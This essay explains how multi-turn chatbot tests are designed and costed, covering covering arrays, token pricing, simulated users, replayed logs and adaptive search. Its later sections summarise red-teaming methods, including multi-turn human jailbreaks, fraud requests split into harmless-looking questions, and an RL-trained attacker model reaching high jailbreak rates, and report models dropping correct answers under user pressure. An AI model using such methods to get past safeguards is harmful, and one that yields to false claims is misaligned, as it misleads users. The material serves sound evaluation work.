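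Combinatorial testing works because software failures rarely depend on many settings at once. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2016), in *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability*, summarise NIST studies from 1999 to 2004 in which one or two parameters caused most failures and three or more caused progressively fewer. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that in a web server, a single value triggered roughly 40% of failures, a pair triggered another 30%, and three or fewer parameters accounted for almost 90%. No fault in the applications it covers required a combination of seven parameters.

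The set of chosen tests is called a *covering array*. By NIST's definition, an array has strength t if, for any t features, every combination of their values appears in at least one test. The table below applies one of NIST's examples to the dinner planner. Four features with two values each allow 16 conversations, but five are enough to cover every combination of values for any two features.

| Test | Allergy | Language | Menu | Sauce request |
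|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stated | English only | kept | direct |
| 2 | stated | switches | changed | indirect |
| 3 | implied | English only | changed | indirect |
| 4 | implied | switches | kept | indirect |
| 5 | implied | switches | changed | direct |

Any two columns include all four combinations. If the failure needs an implied allergy and a changed menu, tests 3 and 5 both contain that combination. If it also needs a direct request, only test 5 contains all three, and only by chance, because the five tests are not guaranteed to cover combinations of three.

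In a conversation, the turns are the settings and the kinds of message are their values. Any t turns can be filled in bᵗ ways, and each test covers only one of them, so a covering array needs at least bᵗ tests, or 100 for pairs of turns with b = 10. The smallest possible size is unknown for most arrays, but a standard construction based on the prime number 11 gives 121 tests for up to 12 turns. Covering every pair of turns in a ten-turn conversation therefore takes between 100 and 121 tests, compared with ten billion to cover every possible conversation.

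For fixed b and t, the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the conversation length n. Two of the 121-test arrays can be combined into 242 tests that cover every pair of turns in conversations of up to 144 turns. This doubles the number of tests but squares the length covered, whereas exhaustive testing squares the number of tests when the length doubles.

There are similar arrays for order. NIST lists 14 tests that put any three of ten events into every possible order, and 44 that do the same for 100 events. These assume that each event happens once. *Ordered t-way Combinations for Testing State-based Systems* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker) allows repetition and deals with systems whose response depends on earlier inputs. One example is a file system that fails only if a program writes to a file after an earlier write has filled it. Six tests that cover all pairs of values miss the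 fault in one order and expose it in another. The paper proves that a series of tests covers every sequence of s combinations exactly when it contains s covering arrays, one after the other. The number of tests therefore rises in proportion to s.

### Two assumptions that conversation breaks

To use a covering array, the tester must be able to set every value independently and in advance. An interactive test doesn't allow this, and a static test does only if the tester accepts some requests that make no sense, such as asking for a noodle sauce after the model has proposed risotto. Ordinary software has the same problem, and Erdem, Inoue and colleagues note that extra constraints often make covering arrays harder to use directly for event sequences.

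One partial remedy is to fill the array with general moves, such as "the user corrects an earlier statement", and have a simulated user word each move to fit the conversation. Some moves will still be impossible, because a user can't object to an error that the model didn't make. Testers can also measure coverage after the conversations are finished. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei point out in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* that any set of tests covers some share of the combinations, whatever it was designed for. A tester could label the moves in finished transcripts and count the pairs that occurred. If 19 of 24 possible pairs occurred, coverage is 79%, and the tester can try for the other five next.

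The second assumption is that the tester knows t. Software engineers can estimate it because they have traced many faults to their causes, and NIST concludes that t need not exceed 6 for most software. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for chatbots. In the peanut sauce example t is 2, but for slow drift it may be nearly the whole length of the conversation, in which case the covering array is no smaller than the full set. Guessing high for safety adds many tests. With b = 10, the minimum is 1,000 for t = 3 and a million for t = 6. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) notes that a fault can always depend on more than t parameters, which is why engineers typically use covering arrays alongside random testing.

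Even when t is right, a covering array guarantees only that each combination appears at least once. That is enough to test a program that always does the same thing, but a chatbot's replies are random, so a single test can miss a failure that occurs only in some runs.

### Attempts with language models and chatbots

Most attempts to use combinatorial testing here have varied a single prompt, so they don't have to deal with replies. *High-quality Conversational Systems* (2022) generates test messages for chatbots that sort each message into a category. Its arrays cover variations in language, such as contractions and spelling mistakes, as well as messages near the boundary between two categories. A test passes if the chatbot assigns the expected category.

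When they wrote *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues knew of only two earlier attempts to apply combinatorial testing to large language models. One replaced words in a sentence with synonyms and covered all pairs of replacements, and the other varied medical prompts in a similar way. Their own study reordered the four options of multiple-choice questions for GPT-3.5 Turbo. There are 24 possible orders, but six are enough to put any three options in every relative order. At least one of the six changed the model's answer on 21% of marketing questions and 98% of algebra questions. Changes that preserve a question's meaning can therefore affect the answer, which is a reason not to merge paraphrases too freely.

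On four subjects, the researchers also ran all 24 orders. The six-order sets flagged 78% to 100% as many questions as the full sets. That is a good result for a quarter of the tests, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues didn't compare these sets with six orders picked at random, which might have done nearly as well. They also found that the model sometimes gave different answers to the same order, so chance explains some of the flagged questions. They suggest that arrays for language models should include each combination more than once.

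*FailureScope* (2026) comes closer to conversation. Its test generator combines each of 110 conversational skills, such as revising an instruction or referring back to something said much earlier, with seven depths of dialogue. The researchers kept 363 hard combinations and ran each one five times on each of five models, for about 9,000 conversations in all. The tests do not systematically cover the 5,995 possible pairs of skills, so they could miss that a model handles revised instructions and distant references separately but not together.

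How testers divide a message into factors also changes what an array guarantees. *M³-Test* (2026) makes this point about tests that alter an image and a question about it at the same time. In conversation, ten kinds of message might be five topics, each in two tones. If the tester treats them as ten values of one factor, covering all pairs of turns takes at least 100 tests. Treating topic and tone as separate factors lowers the minimum to 25, but the array no longer guarantees a test with an angry message about allergies at turn 2 and a request for a sauce at turn 6, because that combination now involves three factors: the tone and topic of turn 2 and the topic of turn 6.

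*M³-Test* judges a reduced set of tests by the failures it exposes, not by its coverage score. It runs the complete library of variations once, then checks which failures the smaller set would have missed. Testers could do the same with short conversations. Ten kinds of message over three turns make 1,000 scripts, and 100 of them can cover every pair of message kinds in any two turns. Running all 1,000 several times would show how many of the failures the 100 catch, and so whether covering pairs is enough for conversations of that length.

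## What does it cost to run and grade one long conversation?

Covering every pair of turns in a ten-turn conversation takes up to 121 tests, and whether a tester can afford them depends on the price of each. Model providers charge per token, and they charge more for the output a model writes than for the input it reads. The target model rereads the whole conversation at each turn, so the tester pays for the first message again at every later turn.

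### How the bill grows with length

Suppose each user message has u tokens and each reply has r. At turn k, the target model reads k user messages and the k − 1 replies it has already given. Over n turns this adds up to:

input tokens = u × n(n + 1)/2 + r × n(n − 1)/2

The output is only r × n tokens. Doubling the length of a conversation therefore doubles the output but roughly quadruples the input.

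In October 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. If each user message is 100 tokens (u = 100) and each reply is 400 (r = 400), or about 75 and 300 English words, a 20-turn conversation uses 97,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens and costs $0.55. A 100-turn conversation uses about 2.5 million input tokens and 40,000 output tokens and costs $10.74, almost twenty times as much.

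The simulated user costs nearly as much as the target model, because it reads the same history before it writes each message. A judge that reads only the finished transcript adds little to the cost. The costs in the table are calculated with Opus 5.5 in all three roles and exclude discounts, hidden reasoning, standing instructions and the judge's short verdict.

| Turns | Target model | Simulated user | Judge, once at the end | Total | Total if the judge grades after every turn |
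|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.17 | $0.11 | $0.02 | $0.30 | $0.39 |
| 20 | $0.55 | $0.42 | $0.04 | $1.01 | $1.39 |
| 50 | $2.87 | $2.55 | $0.10 | $5.52 | $7.97 |
| 100 | $10.74 | $10.10 | $0.20 | $21.04 | $30.94 |

Grading after every turn adds almost $10 to a 100-turn conversation, because the judge must also reread the growing history each time. A tester can avoid this by having the judge grade every turn in a single pass at the end. The drawback is that the judge then has the later turns in its input, which may affect how it grades the early replies.

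At $0.30 each, all ten billion ten-turn scripts would cost about $3 billion. The 121 that cover every pair of turns would cost about $37.

These figures are too low for many frontier models. Some write long hidden reasoning before they reply, and providers charge for it as output. With 2,000 reasoning tokens per turn, the target model's share of the 20-turn conversation would rise from $0.55 to $1.35. Some models also have higher list prices. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Infostart's *Még egy nagyot gurított az Anthropic a tőzsdei megmérettetése előtt* (2026). That is twice the price of Opus 5.5, so the same conversations would cost about $2 and $42.

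List price is only a rough guide to the bill, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same work. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Yet Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, found that Astra matched Fable 5.1's score on its Intelligence Index at about 40% of the cost.

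### Ways to save, and what they give up

*Prompt caching* saves the most money without changing what any model reads. The provider stores its processing of the conversation so far and charges much less to reuse it. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens to store text for five minutes and $0.20 to read it back, a twentieth of the normal input price. If the history is cached at every turn, the 100-turn conversation costs about $2.70 instead of $21. Simulated users reply within five minutes, but human testers may need the one-hour cache, which costs $8 per million tokens to store.

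Caching helps short conversations less because output makes up more of their cost. With caching, the ten-turn conversation would still cost $0.17, and all ten billion scripts would cost $1.7 billion.

Anthropic also charges half price for batches of requests that can wait. Batching works well for grading finished transcripts but poorly for generating conversations, because each message depends on the one before it. A 20-turn conversation has 40 messages, so it would need 40 batches in sequence.

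*Compaction* replaces old turns with a summary, which stops the input from growing. If the target model receives a 500-token summary, the last nine turns and the new message, its share of the cost of a 100-turn conversation falls from $10.74 to $2.73, plus the cost of writing the summaries. Caching alone would reduce it further, to $1.54. Compaction also makes caching less effective, because a provider can reuse stored text only up to the first change, and each new summary changes the text near the beginning.

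Compaction can also change the result. If the summary omits the peanut allergy, the target model fails because it no longer has that information. This is a fair way to test a product that summarises its own conversations, but it doesn't properly test the model's ability to use a long history. Testers can instead compact only what the simulated user reads. The target model then keeps its full history, although the summary may omit questions the simulated user has already asked.

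*Cheaper simulated users and judges* lower the cost without changing the target model. Claude Haiku 4.5 costs a quarter as much per token as Opus 5.5. Using Haiku for both roles would cut the uncached 100-turn total from $21 to about $13, and nearly all of the saving comes from the simulated user.

The simulated user accounts for most of the cost, but it is a risky place to save money. In Inspect Petri, an open-source tool, an "auditor" model plays the user and a judge scores the transcript. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, which gives guidance for the tool, names a weak auditor as the most common cause of disappointing audits. It also warns that weaker judges give noisier scores, which can hide real differences between target models. *Lightweight AI Safety Auditing Framework*, which covers the rival tool SimpleAudit, partly disagrees about judges. It states that differences between judges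 largely cancel out when testers compare target models, while differences between auditors do not. Both sources therefore give a reason to save on the judge before the simulated user.

But grading can be a large part of the bill. In PaperBench, a benchmark in which models try to replicate research papers, attempts are graded on thousands of criteria. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, one attempt by OpenAI's o1 model to replicate a paper cost $400. Grading it cost $66 with the small o3-mini model as judge, but would have cost about $830 with o1.

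A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low bill. Hindustan Times' *Spending on AI Is Becoming Almost Impossible for Businesses to Budget* describes a study of more than 6,800 tasks in which the lower-priced model cost more in 32% of cases. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 85 steps for $1, while the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash took nearly 1,000 steps, cost $14 and failed. An auditor that reasons at length has more room to run up costs like this than a simulated user that writes one short message per turn. Adding a small model to a large one may not save money. The June 2026 post *a cheap specialist judge gets used by agents*, on the forum LessWrong, describes auditing agents that were given a small model that scores toxicity. The agents used it in every audit, but total spending did not fall, and it made some audits worse.

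Smaller test sets work well for static benchmarks. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that researchers cut the computation for one large static benchmark by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. For agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps), the best comparable reduction was a factor of 2 to 3.5, which came from keeping only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts had passed. That filter makes sense for ranking models but not for finding rare failures, because it discards the tasks that models almost always pass, which are where a rare failure would occur.

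Testers can also stop runs early. *EarlyEval* (2026) uses the first part of an agent's run to predict whether it will succeed, which substantially reduces the number of steps on three agent benchmarks while preserving success rates and rankings. Because late turns are the most expensive, ending a 100-turn conversation at turn 50 saves about three quarters of the uncached cost. But testers usually run 100 turns to see what happens in the last 50. A predictor trained on ordinary failures may also miss an unusual one.

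### Many endings from one opening

Salmani and Lewis built trees of conversations from a single opening prompt. Testers can save money by branching later in the conversation. If ten 20-turn conversations share their first 15 turns and then diverge, the tester runs 15 + 10 × 5 = 65 turns instead of 200.

Branching saves a smaller share of the money than of the turns, because it repeats the late turns, which cost the most. For the target model alone, ten separate conversations cost $5.48 without caching, while the branched set costs $2.46, or 45% of the full price for 33% of the turns. With caching, the figure falls to about 34%, because every branch can reuse the stored opening.

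The ten results are also correlated. If the target model misreads the allergy at turn 2, the mistake carries into all ten endings. Under a standard formula from survey statistics, m results with a correlation of ρ between any two are equivalent to m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, the ten endings provide about as much information about the failure rate as 1.8 separate conversations.

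The $2.46 would buy about four and a half separate conversations. Without caching, branching is therefore the better way to estimate a failure rate only if the correlation is below about 0.14, which seems unlikely when three quarters of each conversation is the same. Branching is much better suited to comparing endings, because it holds the opening fixed while a tester checks whether a direct or an indirect request for a sauce causes the failure.

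Inspect Petri's auditor can branch a conversation by returning to an earlier point and trying something else. This makes the judge's input longer, because it includes every abandoned branch as well as the final conversation.

### What testers have paid

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the tool's full default audit as more than 170 scenarios of up to 30 turns each. It says this takes "a few hours and a non-trivial API spend" but gives no dollar figure. With the message lengths and prices in the worked example, 170 conversations of 30 turns would cost about $360, or $100 with caching. Real audits probably cost more. The auditor typically uses the most tokens, because it reasons about its next move at every turn, and the judge scores 38 aspects of each transcript.

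Meridian Labs names compaction and the maximum number of turns as the two main ways to control cost. Lowering the maximum from 30 turns to 15 would cut the uncached bill in the worked example by about 70%.

More detailed cost figures are available for agent benchmarks. An agent's run has the same cost structure as a conversation because the model usually rereads its earlier steps before each new one. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 running nine models on nine benchmarks. The 21,730 runs averaged $1.84 and about 115,000 tokens each, and that token count is close to what the target model handles in the 20-turn example. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) used a later version of the same data and found that testing one agent on eight of the benchmarks cost a median of roughly $800.

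The cost of a single benchmark varies enormously. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* collected these figures for testing one agent once:

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles customer-service requests | $0.31 to $180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes 50 software faults | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | Answers questions that need web searches and reasoning | $7.80 to $2,829 |
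| PaperBench | Replicates 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

Much of the variation comes from the choice of model and "scaffold", the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. Spending more doesn't reliably bring better results. On a benchmark of web tasks, one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171.

These costs also mostly cover one run per task. On τ-bench, the family of tests that includes TAU-bench Airline, performance can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when an agent has to succeed eight times in a row. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) cautions that reported costs, or costs estimated from a sample of tasks, may not match the expense of a full run, so budgets based on other people's figures need a margin for error.

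### What people cost

Human time grows only in proportion to the length of a conversation, because people don't reread the whole history before each message. But even a short conversation costs much more with people than with models. If a tester types 40 words a minute and reads 250, playing the user in the 20-turn example takes about an hour, and a second person needs half an hour to read and grade the 7,500-word transcript. At an assumed $30 an hour for a general tester, the conversation costs about $46, compared with $1 for models in both roles. At an assumed $150 an hour for a doctor or a chemist, it costs about $230.

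The difference narrows in long conversations. At 100 turns, the two people need about seven and a half hours. At the lower rate, that costs $230, or eleven times what the models cost without caching.

Testers usually still need people to check that the simulated user is believable and that the judge grades correctly. Reading 200 transcripts of 20 turns each would take about 100 hours.

Experts cost most when they do the task themselves to provide a comparison. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had experts do this for RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, the experts made 71 attempts, each limited to eight hours. At the assumed expert rate, the maximum of 568 hours would cost $85,000, while the computing time for one pass by a model costs $140 to $840. The experts' results can be reused as a comparison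 for every later model.

### Why cheaper tokens haven't made testing cheaper

The price of a given level of performance has fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks, to estimate how the cost of achieving the same score changes over time. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, the cost fell by a factor of about 5 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 11.5. On competition mathematics, it fell by a factor of about 12 a year. The estimate for software faults was also close to 5, but the data were so sparse that the interval includes the possibility that the cost did not fall.

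A more recent estimate shows prices falling even faster. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the price of answering a GPQA Diamond question with a model that scores at least 81.25% fell thirteenfold per year.

Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best available model on these benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year over the same period. The two trends are compatible because the best models are larger and reason for longer. If the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score needs a hundred times as much computation, the bill rises tenfold. Across all models, the cost of a benchmark run stayed level or rose.

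The range of 3 to 18 is only a rough guide to the cost of long conversations. It rests on only seven record-setting models for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other two benchmarks, and none of the three benchmarks is a dialogue with a user. But the cause that Gundlach and colleagues identify, longer reasoning by larger models, applies at every turn of a conversation.

A tester of frontier models can't choose a cheaper target, because the newest model is the one whose behaviour is unknown. The cost of running the target therefore tends to follow the rising price of the newest models. The cost of the simulated user and the judge can follow the falling price of a given level of quality, as long as last year's quality is good enough. It may not stay good enough for long if the target keeps improving. SimpleAudit advises testers to match the auditor's capability to the range of models under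 test, and following that advice means buying a better simulated user whenever the targets improve.

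## How do testers choose which conversations to run?

A 20-turn conversation costs about a dollar, so a tester with $1,000 can run roughly a thousand. The results will describe only the population those conversations came from. A 2% failure rate estimates how often the model fails in customers' conversations if the tester drew the sample at random from their logs, but not if a colleague wrote the conversations to be difficult. A covering array determines which combinations of messages to include, but the tester still has to decide which kinds of message go into it and who writes them.

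Testers can write scripts, have a model play the user, reuse records of real conversations, hire people, or run a search program that learns from the target model's replies.

### Fixed scripts

People who write fixed scripts base them on what they think users do and models get wrong. For *Hy-MultiTurn*, a Chinese-language benchmark, researchers at Tencent and Peking University prepared 1,340 candidate tasks and kept 209, with dialogues of 12 to 76 turns. In one of them, a user complains about cat hair on her couch, chats about dozens of unrelated things and then asks for ten flowers that are easy to grow. A model that lists lilies fails, because lilies are poisonous to cats.

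The researchers ran several models on the candidate tasks and kept those that separated stronger models from weaker ones. They dropped tasks that had become too easy and tasks that every model failed without revealing anything useful. They then tested 22 model configurations, and the best, GPT-5.5, met every requirement in 41.1% of its responses. The researchers didn't choose the 209 tasks to be typical, so this result doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 goes wrong in 59% of long conversations. The comparison between models is more informative than the percentage.

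Scripts also go out of date. MT-Bench-101, a benchmark from February 2024, includes 73 scripts in which a user casts doubt on a correct answer. Jing Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Stanford University ran these scripts on five models for *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*. Mistral 7B abandoned its correct answer in about a fifth of the scripts. Of the four newer models, three never gave in and one gave in once. The same study used adaptive search to find other wordings that made all four newer models give in, often on more than 40% of the questions. A tester with only the 73 scripts would wrongly conclude that newer models stand by their correct answers.

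Experts can supply kinds of conversation that a benchmark writer would not think of. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, worked with law enforcement and policy experts on multi-turn tests of romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. The models gave more help when the tests broke a request for fraud into a series of innocent-looking questions. The tests draw only on criminal methods that the experts know about, so they leave out new ones.

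### Simulated users

With a simulated user, the tester no longer chooses the messages, only the things that produce them. Under such a test, the probability of one particular conversation path is

P(path) = P(s) × Π P(uₖ | s, hₖ) × P(rₖ | hₖ, uₖ) × cₖ, multiplied over the turns k

Here s is the profile the tester gives the simulated user, including a persona and a goal. At turn k, hₖ is the conversation so far, uₖ is the user's message and rₖ is the model's reply. The last factor, cₖ, is the probability that the conversation continues after turn k or, if turn k is the last, that it ends there. The target model determines only the factor for rₖ. The tester controls the mix of profiles and the stopping rule, and the model that plays the user generates the user's messages.

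*How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a simulator built for a commercial chat agent. Each simulated user has a role, a level of knowledge and a style of speech. Each also has one of five types of goal, such as comparing options or fixing a problem, and one of five strategies: skeptical, curious, impatient, thorough or friendly. A "patience" setting ends the conversation after two to eight turns if the user has made no progress. Across all 108 scenarios, the simulated users reached their goals 77% of the time.

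A figure like 77% depends on the mix of profiles. Suppose an agent fails 20% of impatient users and 1% of everyone else. If the tester gives the five strategies equal weight, the average failure rate is 4.8%. If 60% of real users are impatient, the same agent will fail 12.4% of real users overall.

The simulated user's goal determines which failures a test can find. One of Maiorano's goals has two stages: the user asks which option has the highest score, then tells the agent to apply it to a project. In 23% of such scenarios, the agent answered the question correctly but then failed to act, for example by directing the user to a settings panel. A simulated user who only wanted information would not have exposed this failure. In the same product, response quality on a fixed bank of questions barely correlated with quality in the goal-directed conversations (between −0.15 and 0.14 within one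 synchronised run). These results come from one product and were reported by the test's designer, but they agree with the gaps between single-prompt and multi-turn scores in other studies.

The stopping rule can exclude long conversations without the tester noticing. Maiorano's second simulator generates natural follow-up questions, with a 70% chance of a second turn and a chance that falls by 15 percentage points for each turn after that. Only about 15% of conversations reach a fourth turn, and none can reach a seventh. Such a test would miss the slow loss of accuracy that Canaverde and colleagues measured over 50 turns, however many conversations the tester ran.

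Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) recommends simulated conversations for safety testing. According to Business Standard, the model being tested fails the whole conversation if any reply is inappropriate. In Anthropic's example, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, and only the whole conversation reveals the plan to target vulnerable people. The company's reason for testing this way is that a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth", as quoted in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

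Failing a whole conversation for one inappropriate reply is sensible when a single harmful reply is enough to do damage, but it makes the score depend heavily on conversation length. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of being inappropriate, 5% of five-turn conversations fail and 18% of 20-turn conversations do. The judge's errors add up in the same way, so a judge that wrongly flags one acceptable reply in 200 will fail 22% of flawless 50-turn conversations. Testers who use this rule can therefore compare scores only if their conversations are about equally long.

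Simulated users may also behave differently from real ones. Maiorano cites SimulatorArena, a benchmark that compares simulated users' conversations with real people's. Simulators that worked from a user profile reached a rank correlation of about 0.7 with human ratings, where 1 is an identical ranking and 0 is no relationship. That is probably good enough to tell a much better assistant from a much worse one. It doesn't show that simulated users send unusual messages as often as real users do, and rare failures may depend on those messages.

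In 2026 Anthropic announced a $5 million grant programme for research on how AI affects users' wellbeing. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* advises applicants that simulated users are "useful but imperfect". It asks them to state how the simulation may differ from real behaviour, and to check it against real usage where they can. It also suggests at least 100 distinct items for a complex multi-turn test. Running one profile 100 times would not satisfy that advice, because it would cover only one kind of user.

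### Real conversations, replayed

A random sample of real conversations contains each kind of request in its natural proportion, which neither scripts nor simulated users can guarantee. A developer who keeps logs could draw such a sample before every release, but half of each recorded conversation consists of the old model's replies.

Testers can reuse a log by sending its user messages to the new model one at a time and keeping the new replies. But from the second turn on, the user is responding to something the new model didn't write. Tannenbaum (2026), in *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, gives a made-up example in which someone asks for a light laptop, adds a budget, and then writes "Not that one. Which is better?" If the new model has recommended different laptops, or just one, the message no longer refers to anything. If each follow-up message independently had a 90% chance of fitting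 the new model's replies, all nine follow-ups in a ten-turn conversation would fit only 39% of the time.

The other way is to keep the transcript intact up to some turn, old replies included, and ask the new model only for the next reply. Every message then makes sense in context, but the new model is continuing another model's conversation, so, as in the TURNWISE experiment, the test can't show how its own early mistakes would affect its later replies. The tester also gets only one new reply from each transcript unless a simulated user takes over.

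Taking only the last message from each log, as a tester might do to try to avoid both problems, would often lose requirements the user stated earlier. Tannenbaum analysed the user messages in 670 English conversations from a commercial source and 7,463 from PRISM, a public collection. He looked for words that signal nine types of requirement, such as a budget, a location, a time or a correction. In 50% of the commercial conversations and 45% of the PRISM ones, the user had stated at least one type of requirement earlier that was missing from the last message. In conversations with five or more user turns, the share was over 70% in both sources.

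The last message also contained only about 36% of the different content words the user had used in the whole conversation. The figure is low because the last message is short. A random selection of the user's words of the same length would contain nearly as many (34% to 36%). Tannenbaum did not run any model with and without the earlier messages, so his study shows that information is lost without them but not how often the answer would change.

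Tannenbaum's figures are also useful for checking simulated users. In real conversations, about one follow-up message in five introduced a new type of requirement, while the simulated user in Laban and colleagues' sharding experiments typically added a new piece of the task in every message. The real difference is smaller than it appears, because Tannenbaum's word lists miss many additions and two pieces of a task can be of the same type. Even so, real users seem to spend more of their turns on things other than adding to the task. A tester who wants a realistic failure rate could adjust the simulated user until its transcripts give figures similar to those from real conversations.

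Transcripts can't show why a user added a requirement. Tannenbaum notes that a user who adds a budget may have had it in mind from the start or thought of it only after seeing the options. If the user had it in mind from the start, the message would suit almost any model's reply, but otherwise it depends on what the old model offered. A tester who replays the log therefore can't easily tell which messages are safe to reuse.

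The Tencent researchers had logs of failed conversations from a live chatbot but chose not to test on them. They argue that raw logs are impossible to control or reproduce, and that each one mixes several causes of failure. They used the logs only to derive the benchmark's six mechanisms of failure, and wrote or rewrote all 209 dialogues themselves.

To check how many real failures the six mechanisms account for, the researchers labelled 1,875 other conversations from a pool that an earlier filter had marked as likely to contain problems. They found a substantive problem in 1,354 of these, and 643 (47.5%) of those matched one of the six mechanisms. Most of the others were invented facts, failed tools, gaps in specialist knowledge, or problems with safety and refusals. They report that most failures to keep track of a conversation did match one of the six.

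The 47.5% is valuable because few benchmarks come with any measurement of how well they cover real failures. It is the share of problem conversations whose mechanism the benchmark represents, but the 209 dialogues might still miss many versions of each mechanism. The pool of problem conversations also came from a filter, which may have excluded smooth, confident answers with hidden errors. Coverage is higher than 47.5% for a tester who cares only about conversation tracking, but about half of the known problems lie outside the test, which matters to someone deciding whether to release the chatbot.

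### Human testers

Human testers can notice an odd reply and change their approach mid-conversation. Developers often ask specialists to try to get round a model's safeguards, a practice called red-teaming. Google DeepMind uses specialist teams for this alongside automated tests, according to Business Standard. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, found that human attackers using several turns succeeded over 70% of the time against defences that had stopped more than 90% of automated single-message attacks. The attacker and the number of turns both changed, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

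The main limits are cost and the choice of testers. At the hourly rates assumed earlier, $1,000 pays for about 21 conversations of 20 turns with a general tester, or four with a doctor or chemist. Employees are cheaper to recruit, but Maiorano points out that developers rarely probe a system the way a confused user would, because they know what it is supposed to do.

Even ordinary volunteers may not have ordinary conversations, because their instructions affect what they say. PRISM asked participants to talk to models about their values, about something controversial, or about anything they liked. In the conversations about values, 49% of last messages left out a requirement that the user had stated earlier, compared with 43% in each of the other two groups. The difference is small, but it comes from one line of instructions, and a paid attacker with a target to meet will differ far more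 from a customer.

### Adaptive search

Human attackers learn from one attempt to the next, and a search program can do the same thousands of times. Huang and colleagues sort the ways of generating test conversations into three families, according to what the method learns from the target model:

- *Prior knowledge only*. The messages come from a benchmark or from a model that has instructions about what to test. Nothing the target does affects them.
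- *Offline interaction*. The method uses replies from the target, but not replies to the message it is currently trying to improve. One version trains a model on a large set of existing conversations to work backwards from a reply to the message that might have produced it. An ordinary simulated user also belongs here, because it reads earlier replies but doesn't learn which of its messages worked.
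- *Online interaction*. The method sends a message, sees whether the reply shows the unwanted behaviour, and changes how it writes the next attempt.

Their own online method, EMBER, trains a small language model, the "policy", to write user messages. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high score more likely. The policy is Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). One round of training works as follows.

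1. The policy reads the test objective and, in most tasks, the opening of a conversation. It writes 32 alternative next messages, each preceded by a short statement of strategy such as "Challenge the answer".
2. The target model replies to each of the 32 messages.
3. In the two-turn version, the policy writes one more message in each of the 32 conversations, and the target replies again.
4. A program or a judge model gives each conversation a score r.
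5. Training makes the policy more likely to write the messages from conversations that scored above average, and less likely to write the others. The size of the change depends on (r − μ)/σ, where μ is the mean of the 32 scores and σ is their standard deviation.

EMBER avoids exponential growth in step 3 by branching only at the first message the policy writes. This produces 32 conversations however many turns follow. If the policy wrote 32 alternatives at every turn, two turns would produce 1,024 conversations and three turns 32,768. The drawback is that training never compares two different second messages after the same first exchange. When a conversation succeeds, it is hard to tell which message led to the success.

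Early versions of the policy also tended to repeat themselves, so the researchers added a penalty for using the same phrases in consecutive turns. Because those versions explored too few approaches, the policy now has to state a strategy first. In one experiment, that step raised the success rate from about 40% to almost 80%.

#### Three tasks and five target models

The researchers tested EMBER on three tasks. In *self-affirmation*, the target model has correctly answered one of the 73 MT-Bench-101 questions, and the search succeeds if a user can make the model say it was mistaken. In one conversation, Qwen3-8B correctly named Novak Djokovic as the winner of the 2021 Australian Open and kept its answer when the user first objected. The user then claimed that the official tour website listed Alexander Zverev as the winner and demanded an apology. The model said it had made a mistake and named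 Zverev.

The second task, *inference memory*, resembles the peanut allergy example. The user states a preference early in the conversation, and the search succeeds if the target later violates it. The researchers used 20 dialogues from MultiChallenge, another multi-turn benchmark. In the third task, *jailbreaking*, the policy starts without any conversation history and has to make the target produce one of 574 harmful texts.

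The table shows the average success rate over five target models, calculated from the paper's results for each model.

| Method | Self-affirmation | Inference memory | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark scripts | 4% | 25% | not tested |
| Model with instructions, no learning | 2% | 8% | 4% |
| Offline training | 10% | 0% | 15% |
| EMBER, one turn | 42% | 15% | 77% |
| EMBER, two turns | 39% | 19% | 35% |

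The paper's headline figures for online search (45%, 19% and 77%) match the table only if one uses the better-performing version of EMBER for each model. A tester who must choose a version in advance should expect somewhat lower figures, and on jailbreaking the wrong choice would cut the success rate by more than half.

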